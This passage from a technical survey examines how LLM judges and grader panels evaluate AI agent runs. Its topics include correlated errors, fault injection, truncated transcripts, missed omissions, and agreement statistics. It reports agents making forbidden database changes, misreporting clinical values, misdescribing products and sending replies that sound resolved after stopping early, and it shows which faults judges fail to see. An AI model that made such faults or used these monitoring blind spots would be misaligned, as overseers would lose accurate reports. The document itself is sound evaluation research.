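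The researchers tested a simple version of the model on forecasts of 123 world events by 44 people chosen for their good records. Its Brier score, or mean squared error, was 0.123, a modest improvement on the 0.132 for a plain average, but the researchers had to estimate the overlap in evidence from the forecasts. An evaluator who decides what each grader sees knows the overlap, although two graders with the same transcript may still rely on different parts of it. The model also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. This is the harder condition to meet with LLM judges, many of which return only a pass or a fail.

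### How many votes a panel is worth

If graders' errors are correlated, the panel is worth fewer votes than it has members. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes with the same amount of noise:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of r, the graders count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Six graders with a correlation of 0.5 count as 6 / 3.5, or about 1.7 votes. At that correlation, no number of graders can count as more than 1 / 0.5 = 2 votes.

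The formula measures noise, so a panel can have many effective votes and still miss most faults. On faulty runs in the three-part example, when the fault is equally likely to be in any part, the graders' errors have a correlation of about −0.36, because the grader who sees the faulty part is usually right and the others are usually wrong. The formula would count the three graders as almost 11 votes, but a majority vote catches only 8.8% of faults.

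Panels of language models became popular partly because of early results from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the panel's kappa with human graders was 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of chatbots also correlated more strongly with the public ranking on Chatbot Arena (0.92 against 0.82), and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run.

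Much of GPT-4's deficit on Natural Questions came from the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.73. On another question set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel. The panel and GPT-4 also saw the same evidence, so the study shows the possible gain from combining different models, not from combining different evidence.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's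 answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of LLM judges. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72% of items, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted 94%. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

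Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagree on. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

| Task in Kohli's tests | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
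| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response, RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

An evaluator needs labelled data to identify a panel's best judge before replacing the panel with it, and some panels are more accurate than their best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check e-commerce labels. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any one of them. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

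Sampling the same judge repeatedly adds very little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled a small Qwen model several times on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Error correlations for the Qwen models in this test were between 0.94 and 0.97. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors had been independent.

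The case for a small panel is stronger when judges differ mainly in strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that average bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings fell as the panel grew from one to five judges, with the largest gain from the second judge. Bias fell further when the judges differed in other settings as well as in model. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of three current models and reports that much of their disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. If strictness were the only difference, a majority vote would always return the middle judge's verdict. This protects the score from the harshest and the most lenient judge, but it can't correct an error that all three share.

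These experiments mostly varied the model and kept the evidence the same, so they don't measure how much a panel gains when its graders see different evidence. They do suggest that adding more judge models is a poor substitute for giving the judges new evidence. Adding a different kind of grader may also help, since the rule-based checker has improved results from clinical judges.

### Estimating each grader's error rates

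A vote count gives every grader equal weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights graders by their estimated error rates without knowing the right answers. It usually starts by provisionally accepting the majority verdict on each run. It then estimates each grader's sensitivity and specificity against those verdicts, uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each run is faulty, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

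The method assumes that graders' errors are independent given the run's true status. Graders with the same narrow view break this assumption, and the method can then treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 runs contain a fault like the one in the kettle run. Two reply-only judges pass all 100, and a full-view grader correctly flags the 20. Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates that no run is faulty and that the full-view grader has a false-alarm rate of 20%. The correct explanation fits the votes equally well, so the votes alone can't show which explanation is right.

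The method made little difference in Kohli's tests, even when all the judges had the same evidence. It was 1.3 points less accurate than a majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points more accurate on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy helped by at most 0.2 points.

Some trusted labels can show which graders are accurate. *Beyond Consensus* estimated the error rates of 14 LLM judges and the quality of the systems they graded. The judges assessed feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and people had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Without these labels, the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five of the six models, the largest error for the sixth was 1.2 points. The method, like a shared Rogan-Gladen correction, relies on each judge having the same error rates for every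 system.

### Minority vetoes and missing grades

A minority veto, which fails an item once a set number of graders object, falls between a majority vote and the any-flag rule. *Beyond Consensus* tried this because most of its judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. When most judges are this lenient, a majority vote mostly reproduces their leniency. The best veto required objections from four of the 14 judges and caught 31% of invalid feedback, compared with 19% for the majority vote.

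Missing grades also affected the two rules differently. The majority rule accepted feedback only if at least eight judges called it valid, so a missing grade counted against the feedback. Under the veto rule, a missing grade didn't count as a veto.

| Rule | Grades missing | Largest error in the share of valid feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9.7% | 14.8 points |
| Majority, after repair | 3.5% | 4.8 points |
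| Four-judge veto, after repair | 3.5% | 2.8 points |

The veto performed about as well before the repair, but the number of rejections can be nearly correct even when many verdicts are wrong. About 75 in every 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid. At the reported error rates, the veto would catch 23 of these and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones, for a total of 65 rejections. That is close to 75 because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, but most of the rejections are mistakes.

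An evaluator also needs labelled data to choose the number of vetoes, and the best number could change with the judges or the views. Even requiring only one veto has limits, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges.

Inspect handles missing grades more cautiously. When an evaluator supplies several grader models, according to UK AISI, a grade wins only if more than half of the whole panel returns it. A grader whose output contains no readable grade casts no vote, but the number of votes required stays the same. With three graders and one missing, the other two must agree, or the sample goes unscored. The older rule, still available as a setting, takes the most common grade, so the order in which the evaluator listed the models could decide a tie. *SLMJury* (2026) uses a similar safeguard, recording a verdict as undefined unless at least two of its three judges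 agree.

If each of three graders independently fails to return a readable grade 10% of the time, and any two that do return one disagree on 15% of runs, Inspect's rule leaves about 6% of pass/fail samples unscored. In 2.8% of samples there are fewer than two grades, and in 3.6% there are only two and they disagree. Inspect's metrics exclude unscored samples. If graders disagree more often on difficult samples, this exclusion carries the same risk as dropping long runs, so the evaluator should re-grade unscored samples where possible.

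Inspect's majority rule is a reasonable default for its built-in panel, whose members all see the same evidence. Evaluators can also apply the rule to custom scorers, but if each scorer reads a different part of the run, it would discard most of the faults that only one scorer can see, as in the three-part example. Inspect keeps the built-in panel's individual votes in the score's metadata. An evaluator who keeps the same record for custom scorers can apply an any-flag rule later without grading the runs again.

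## How much missing evidence changes verdicts

Whether to discard, correct, accept or pool a partial-view score depends on how much the missing evidence changes verdicts, and in which direction. Re-grading thousands of runs is hard to justify if a judge loses only a little accuracy on trimmed transcripts, but its scores aren't worth pooling if it can no longer tell faulty runs from clean ones. Researchers can rarely measure this effect on ordinary runs, because nobody knows for certain which of them are faulty, and human labelers may miss the same faults as the judge. Several researchers have therefore planted the faults themselves.

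### Planting faults in clean runs

This method, called fault injection, comes from software engineering, where programmers have long checked their tests by putting known bugs into working code. To test a judge, a researcher copies a run known to be correct and introduces an error into one step. The same judge then grades the original and the copy separately, and the researcher calculates how well it tells them apart, which is called paired discrimination. The researcher already knows which run contains the error, so no annotator has to label it.

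*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a correct agent run, including cutting it off at the midpoint and removing a step. Each change has to make the run worse, but removing a redundant step may leave it as good as before. The paper gives test results only for ordinary text, not for agent runs.

Mohammadi avoided this problem by writing the agent's procedure first. A scripted agent on a simulated support desk follows the procedure exactly, and the injector then makes one edit that violates the procedure. The program replays the edited calls on the simulated desk, so the tool results still match the calls. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Two judges graded the runs, both using the mid-sized model Qwen2.5 14B. One saw only the customer's request and the reply, while the other saw the full run and was told to check each step.

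| Fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
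| Stops early with a holding message | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |
| None (clean run) | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge flagged both the clean and the faulty run in a pair, or neither. Its detection rates differ between these four types only because of where the injector could place each fault. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case. The injector can remove a pre-refund eligibility check only from runs with a refund, which this judge tends to flag even when they are clean. Without the clean originals for comparison, a researcher might have reported that a reply-only judge catches three quarters of skipped checks.

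The step judge caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

The step judge missed most invented promises even when it saw the whole run. The injector used four different sentences. The judge flagged the one about an apology voucher all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 runs. In one case, the judge went through all six steps and still passed a reply claiming that the agent had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the run. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also saw the whole run and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a 99% detection rate but no discrimination.

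### Separating the view from the instruction

The two 14B judges differed in both the evidence they saw and the task they performed, so Mohammadi later tested all four combinations of evidence and task. The table gives paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
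| Every step and the reply | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling a judge to check steps it couldn't see had no benefit, as the proof for view-blind faults predicts. Showing it the steps while asking only about the reply gave about two thirds of the full benefit. In that condition, the judge flagged all 100 runs with a skipped check or a wrong refund, but only 32 of the 50 with an invented product and 6 of the 50 with a redundant lookup. An evaluator who gives a judge full transcripts but keeps a prompt that asks only about the reply may therefore miss the less obvious faults and wrongly conclude that the extra evidence helped little.

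### Which evidence matters most

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied the same design to agents that work with simulated patient records, looking up laboratory results, recording vital signs, and ordering tests and medication. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of clean runs, using eight kinds of error, such as a wrong patient, a tenfold change in dose, or a missing laboratory check. Six open-weight judges graded the runs under four views, each adding information to the one before. The table shows their results when the prompt told the judges to examine each step.

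| What the judges saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged | Discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the responses from the records system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, judges that saw only the answer flagged 56% of clean runs and discriminated no better. Changing the instruction but not the evidence changed discrimination by at most 0.10, a much smaller effect than in Mohammadi's test.

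The zero in the "answer changed" column is more surprising than the one next to it, because in these runs the fault did reach the judges' view and they still couldn't detect it. Over half of these faults are misreported clinical values, and a wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one to a judge without the laboratory result. Counting only the faults that leave a view unchanged therefore underestimates how many faults judges can't detect from that view.

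From tool calls alone, the judges caught many faults but still flagged 39% of clean runs, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether the records justified an order. Adding the tool responses raised overall discrimination by 0.39 and cut false alarms to 7%. Evaluators who save space by keeping every call and shortening the results, as the Huawei system does with results that its rules mark as normal, may therefore get less accurate verdicts.

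Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help the judges overall, and it lowered their discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, from about 0.63 to 0.45, possibly because they trusted the agent's account over the record. But when Ghafouri reviewed 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, he found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction and passed the run anyway.

The best single judge had a discrimination score of 0.81. Combining all six judges raised it only to about 0.85, because they mostly made the same mistakes. Adding a rule-based checker that could access the full patient record helped more.

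| Fault | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Swapped unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults, but the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. The 97% doesn't account for false alarms, and Ghafouri's clean runs can't show how many the checker would add, because a run had to pass the checker to count as clean.

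### Hiding evidence and putting it back

Another way to measure the effect is to change only what the judge sees of each run. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) did this in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* with about 2,200 items from four agent benchmarks. Seven models judged each item with the original record, with part of it hidden, and with the hidden part restored.

| What the researchers hid | Correct verdicts that became wrong or unusable |
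|---|---|
| Individual steps, replaced by one higher-level action | 31.0% |
| Work that the agent had delegated, apart from its result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, replaced by a marker | 20.3% |

Restoring the evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, so random variation between gradings probably explains only a small part of the loss. The loss percentages leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right, so they don't measure drops in accuracy. For example, if a judge is 70% accurate and loses 30% of its correct verdicts, its accuracy falls to 49% only if none of its wrong verdicts become right.

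The prompt affected how the judges failed. Judges asked for a direct verdict more often gave a wrong one, while those told to cite evidence and decide whether it was sufficient more often abstained. Gemini 3.7 Flash, judging individual steps with some actions merged, lost 18% of its correct verdicts with the direct prompt and 33% with the evidence prompt. An evaluator might still prefer the evidence prompt because abstentions, unlike confident mistakes, show which runs need a full-view re-grade.

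### When the judge can't see what happens next

A judge that monitors an agent as it works has to score each action before the later steps happen. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much those later steps matter in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. They used a model called JEV to score, from 0 to 1, whether each action had helped to achieve the goal. In one run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet but first put it there cold.

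| Action | Score with only the run so far | Score with the action's result | Score with the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Before seeing the rest of the run, JEV overrated the premature shortcut and underrated the preparation. Seeing the immediate result made this worse, because it showed a mug in the cabinet, as the task seemed to require. Across 2,849 actions in 167 runs, an average of 17 per run, an action's rank within its run shifted by an average of 1.95 places when JEV saw the action's immediate result and 3.30 places when it saw the whole run.

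Later steps can also reveal the outcome, which may lead a judge to reward every action in a successful run. Liu and colleagues found that this depended largely on the question they asked the judge. JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when asked whether the task would succeed, but 0.36 higher when asked whether the action had helped. Even with hindsight, JEV still wrongly scored the premature placement higher than the trip to the microwave.

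Scores from a live monitor and scores assigned after the run are based on different evidence, even if the model and the question are the same. Pooling them would mix judgments of how promising an action looked with judgments of how useful it turned out to be.

### Faults that leave nothing to point at

A judge can also miss an omission even when it has all the evidence. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in clinical notes that AI systems write from recorded consultations. They removed one fact from each of 293 accurate notes and added or altered one in each of 202 others. Their judges read the complete transcript alongside each note.

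The researchers counted how often a judge scored the flawed note below the accurate version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. A judge can compare an altered statement with the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text in the note to check. Asking explicitly about completeness mostly made the judges more likely to flag any note, accurate or not. With a yes/no question, they flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the accurate ones.

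Turning the search for missing facts into a series of lookups helped the judge catch omissions. In one version, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then checked the note for each fact. This caught 24.6% of the omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of accurate notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure, with more room for reasoning, caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the note restated the missing fact somewhere else.

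Those eight designs used a GPT-family model without extended reasoning, so newer judges may do better. But when Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini reasoning model, the gap remained, with scores of 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on other errors.

These results seem to conflict with the support-desk test, where the step judge caught every skipped eligibility check. The difference is probably that Mohammadi had put an eight-point procedure in the prompt, which gave the judge a list of things to look for. In the kettle run, the refund policy would provide such a list.

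Human graders may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people and LLM judges who see the same evidence can still differ most on skipped steps.

Fox and colleagues also describe earlier tests in which language models found missing passages much more easily when researchers marked the gaps. Nobody can do this for a clinical note, because marking a gap requires knowing what is missing. But an evaluator who truncates a transcript knows where the cuts are and can mark each one. The marker shows the judge only that something is missing, though. Sheshanarayana and Goli left a marker in their shortened histories, and a fifth of the correct verdicts still failed.

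### Does missing evidence always raise scores?

Most of the examples so far would make an agent look better than it is, because a judge that can't see a fault passes the run. Crowd workers in Siro and colleagues' study also gave more positive ratings when they had no context. But a judge that requires proof of success may fail a good run when that proof is missing.

In *WebVoyager* (2024), an early test of web agents, people judged the runs from all the screenshots and actions, while GPT-4V received the task, the agent's answer and a varying number of the last screenshots.

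| Screenshots shown to GPT-4V | Success rate it reported | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last two | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last three | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

Human graders put the agent's success rate at 59.1%. The judge's estimate was close to that when it saw every screenshot, but 11 percentage points too low when it saw only the last one. The final page of a shopping task may show a suitable product without showing that the agent first sorted the results by price.

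*AgentRewardBench* (2025), a set of 1,302 web-agent runs labelled by experts, reports a similar result with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The judge always saw the agent's actions and reasoning, but only sometimes saw the final page. It recognised 74% of the successful runs without the page and 82% with both a screenshot and a text version of it. The share of its passes that were correct hardly changed (61% and 62%), so it passed slightly fewer runs without the page.

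Yet the judges in *AgentRewardBench* usually overestimated agents' success rates. On one group of tasks, a GPT-4o judge given the text of the final page reported a success rate of 52.6% for an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL, where experts had found 33.3%. For an agent based on GPT-4o, it reported 50.0% against the experts' 42.3%. The judge therefore reversed the experts' ranking of the two agents. The researchers didn't test a judge with every page, so the partial view may not be the whole cause, but one of their examples shows how it can contribute. The Qwen agent opened a product in the first row but described it as the one in the second row, and a judge without screenshots accepted this description.

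A judge with too little evidence can also flag many sound runs as faulty. If 20% of the clinical runs were faulty, then at Ghafouri's average rates, judges with the full view would flag about 22% of all runs, and judges with only the answer would flag about 54%. The agent would appear to fail more than twice as often because the evaluator withheld evidence.

So the direction in which verdicts change depends on what a judge assumes when the evidence doesn't settle the question, and that assumption isn't stable. Mohammadi told the judge that saw only the reply that unseen steps were not evidence of a failure, but it still flagged 33 of 100 clean runs. With the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, it flagged 23 of those 100. The output format had also changed slightly, but this didn't affect the verdicts. Detection rates for the four faults that leave the reply unchanged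 fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A correction based on the older error rates would have been wrong, even though the evidence and the model were the same.

### Text that disappears without anyone noticing

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had removed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a study in which the researcher unknowingly cut the false answers short. The study tested whether LLM judges could tell a correct answer from a false one in Turkish. A language model wrote the false answers, and the code used one output limit, five tokens, for both these answers and the judges' one-letter verdicts. As a result, the false answers averaged about two words.

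One judge, GLM, chose correctly about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap came from a five-token limit on the model that wrote the false answers, but the usual checks did not reveal this. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and the small share of Turkish in GLM's training data seemed to explain it. When Ballı had a different model without the limit write the false answers, GLM's accuracy rose to 100%, which at first looked like an interaction between the two models.

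Ballı found the error by reading the answers. In 81% of the items, the false answer was only the start of a conversational phrase such as "Of course". In 12%, it was a copy of the correct answer, so the judge had no right choice. Fixing the limit raised GLM's accuracy on the controlled set from 61% to 100%. A majority vote of three judges had scored 96% on the damaged items, so using a panel would have hidden the problem.

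The damage also distorted a real effect. Another judge, DeepSeek, preferred answers with a bullet point 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long and 81% of the time when they had at least 16 words. An evaluator who saw only the short answers would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek preferred answers without a bullet point.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating anything. If 30% of the items are damaged, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one damaged item, but if 10% are damaged, it takes 44. A program can do the check when evaluators can specify what each item should look like. Ballı deliberately made 20 of 50 automatic edits fail, and a simple comparison with the original text found all 20. Evaluators can catch silent truncation the same way, by comparing the text the judge received with the stored transcript.

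### Planted faults and real ones

Fault injection shows what a judge can catch, but not how often an agent makes each kind of error. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the 60 support cases that Mohammadi let the 14B model handle. All were early stops, which change the reply. The checker found none of the skipped checks or wrong refunds that make up much of the injected set, but it can't detect two of the six fault types, so it may have missed some faults.

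The step judge flagged 6 of these 13 natural early stops, compared with 44 of 50 planted ones. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. In the planted stops, the reply was always an obvious holding message. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step judge flagged 4 of them. Thirteen faults are too few to rank the two judges, but a judge's measured performance clearly depends on the mix of faults. In the main test, the reply-only judge's discrimination was 0.66 on early stops and 0.16 over all the faults.

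In the clinical study, Ghafouri ran the rule checker on 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark had passed, and it flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. Real agents therefore do commit faults that a correct outcome hides, though rarely in these short tasks. When faults are this rare, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms; at a fault rate of 1%, only a quarter of the best judge's flags would be correct.

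Fox and colleagues tested their judges on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a reviewer-confirmed omission. None of the flagging thresholds they had set on planted omissions carried over to these notes. After they reset the threshold, the prompt that lists facts first still caught more omissions than the best of the eight original designs, with half as many false alarms.

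## Whether agreement between graders shows that scores are valid

Evaluators often cite agreement as evidence that their scores are valid, whether a judge gives the same verdict twice, two judges match each other, or a judge matches human labels. Agreement makes random error an unlikely explanation for the scores, because graders who guessed independently would often differ. It does not rule out an error that all the graders share, such as a unanimous pass from reply-only judges in the kettle run.

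Disagreement can be just as misleading. One grader reads only the reply and reports that nothing in it suggests a violation. Another reads the full transcript and the policy and reports that the agent never checked the delivery date. Both reports are true, but they would count as a disagreement in a table of agreement rates, which would imply that one grader made a mistake.

### Four evaluators of the same runs

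Im compared evaluators with different information on tau2-bench. In this benchmark, a language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, talking to a simulated customer and changing database records under a written policy. Im ran 90 tasks three times each with two agent models and four configurations of safety checks, producing 2,160 episodes. Four automatic evaluators scored every episode.

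| Evaluator | What it receives |
|---|---|
| State-based scoring | The final database state, the correct state and the required actions |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | The customer's situation and a trimmed transcript |
| The same judge with the policy | The same material and the full policy document |
| Write check | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one occurred |

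The LLM judge graded each episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched state-based scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Chance agreement inflates both figures. The judge passed about 96% of the episodes, and a grader that passed 95% at random would match itself about 90% of the time. State-based scoring passed only 53%. Im's counts imply a kappa of about 0.07 between the judge and state-based scoring, which is barely better than chance. In almost all of the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that state-based scoring failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that state-based scoring failed, and failed only 17 of those that state-based scoring passed.

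These figures can't show which evaluator was right, so two people labelled 120 of the episodes. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. The table shows how often each evaluator matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about the database |
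|---|---|---|---|
| State-based scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| LLM judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The judge that consistently repeated its own verdicts barely outperformed a rule that approves everything. None of the four evaluators beat that rule on policy compliance.

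In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy said it couldn't cancel. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The write check was certain to catch all 11, because Im counted only changes that the benchmark hadn't called for, which are the changes the check looks for. All 53 episodes with a wrong decision about the database are a better test. The write check caught 24 of them, compared with 40 for state-based scoring and 8 for the judge.

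Other researchers have also found that repeatability is easy to achieve and is weak evidence of validity. Sunkavalli found that 38–100% of the variation between repeated essay gradings came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero made the scores more repeatable but hardly changed how harsh each judge was. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that 99.8% of repeated gradings were at first identical because the software between the researcher and the models was returning stored answers.

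In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses. Their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human rating, although the nine human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. The judges were given the full question and response, so a judge can give repeatable scores and still be a poor judge even when no evidence is missing.

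### A judge that can't use the evidence won't miss it

Im's judge worked from transcripts trimmed to 600 characters per tool result and about 12,000 overall. The software marked where it had removed the middle, but the prompt described the transcript as full. Of the 120 labelled episodes, 57 exceeded 12,000 characters before any trimming. In the retail tasks, the 600-character cap shortened at least 59% of tool results, since that share was longer than 800 characters.

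To test whether truncation explained the judge's failures, Im then had it grade the labelled episodes again with nothing removed. Agreement with the human labels changed by at most 2.0 percentage points on each of the three questions, and no change was statistically significant. The verdict changed in 8 of the 120 episodes when the judge didn't have the policy and in 5 when it did. Without the policy, the judge now passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes instead of all 11. These results show fairly clearly that truncation didn't explain the failures.

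Truncation may still be harmful. Even with the full transcript, this judge caught only 6 of the 53 wrong decisions about the database. If trimming hid half of the faults it could detect, it would miss three more, a difference that could easily go undetected in a test of this size. With the same trimming, a judge that caught 34 of the 53 would miss 17 more. By the earlier formula, hiding a share h of the faults lowers a judge's discrimination d by h × d, so the drop is small when d is near zero, however much the view hides.

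Im also tested two stronger judges, but only with full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions flagged (of 53) | Fully correct episodes flagged (of 55) | Difference in flag rates | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 1 | 10 points | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 7 | 0 | 13 points | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 4 | 19 points | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 | 13 points | 10 |
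| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 11 | 44 points | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 51 | 40 | 23 points | 0 |
| Write check | 24 | 2 | 42 points | 0 |
| State-based scoring | 40 | 9 | 59 points | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy separated good episodes from bad ones far better than GPT-4.1 mini did, so truncation could have reduced its performance much more. Im never gave it the trimmed transcripts, so the size of that reduction is unknown. Sheshanarayana and Goli's measure avoids this problem because it counts only verdicts that a judge got right with the original record.

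When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also gave failing grades to 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct. The extra evidence made it stricter and worse at distinguishing correct episodes from incorrect ones. Some of these failing grades may reflect a difference in standards, because the annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent later corrected.

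Trimming can affect even GPT-4.1 mini, as another part of the study shows. In some configurations, the model checked each database change before it took effect, using a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest left it out. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status. As a judge, the same model passed almost everything, so the effect of missing evidence seems to depend on the task as well as the model. Im traced two such rejections in detail but didn't measure how common they were.

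### What the human labels can settle

The two annotators in Im's study had the policy, the full transcript and a list of database changes with their results. Working independently, they reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.48 on its decision about the database, but only 0.32 on policy compliance. They then met and agreed that an episode complies with the policy if its final state does, even if the agent made a mistake and corrected it.

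After the two annotators relabelled the episodes under this rule, their raw agreement on policy rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa fell to 0.31. Both marked more episodes as compliant this time, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.32 to 0.60.

Graders with the same nearly complete evidence still disagreed about policy in a quarter of the episodes, so missing evidence isn't necessarily the cause when a person and a judge disagree that often. The evaluators' 60–67% match with the policy labels also looks better when compared with the annotators' 74% match with each other.

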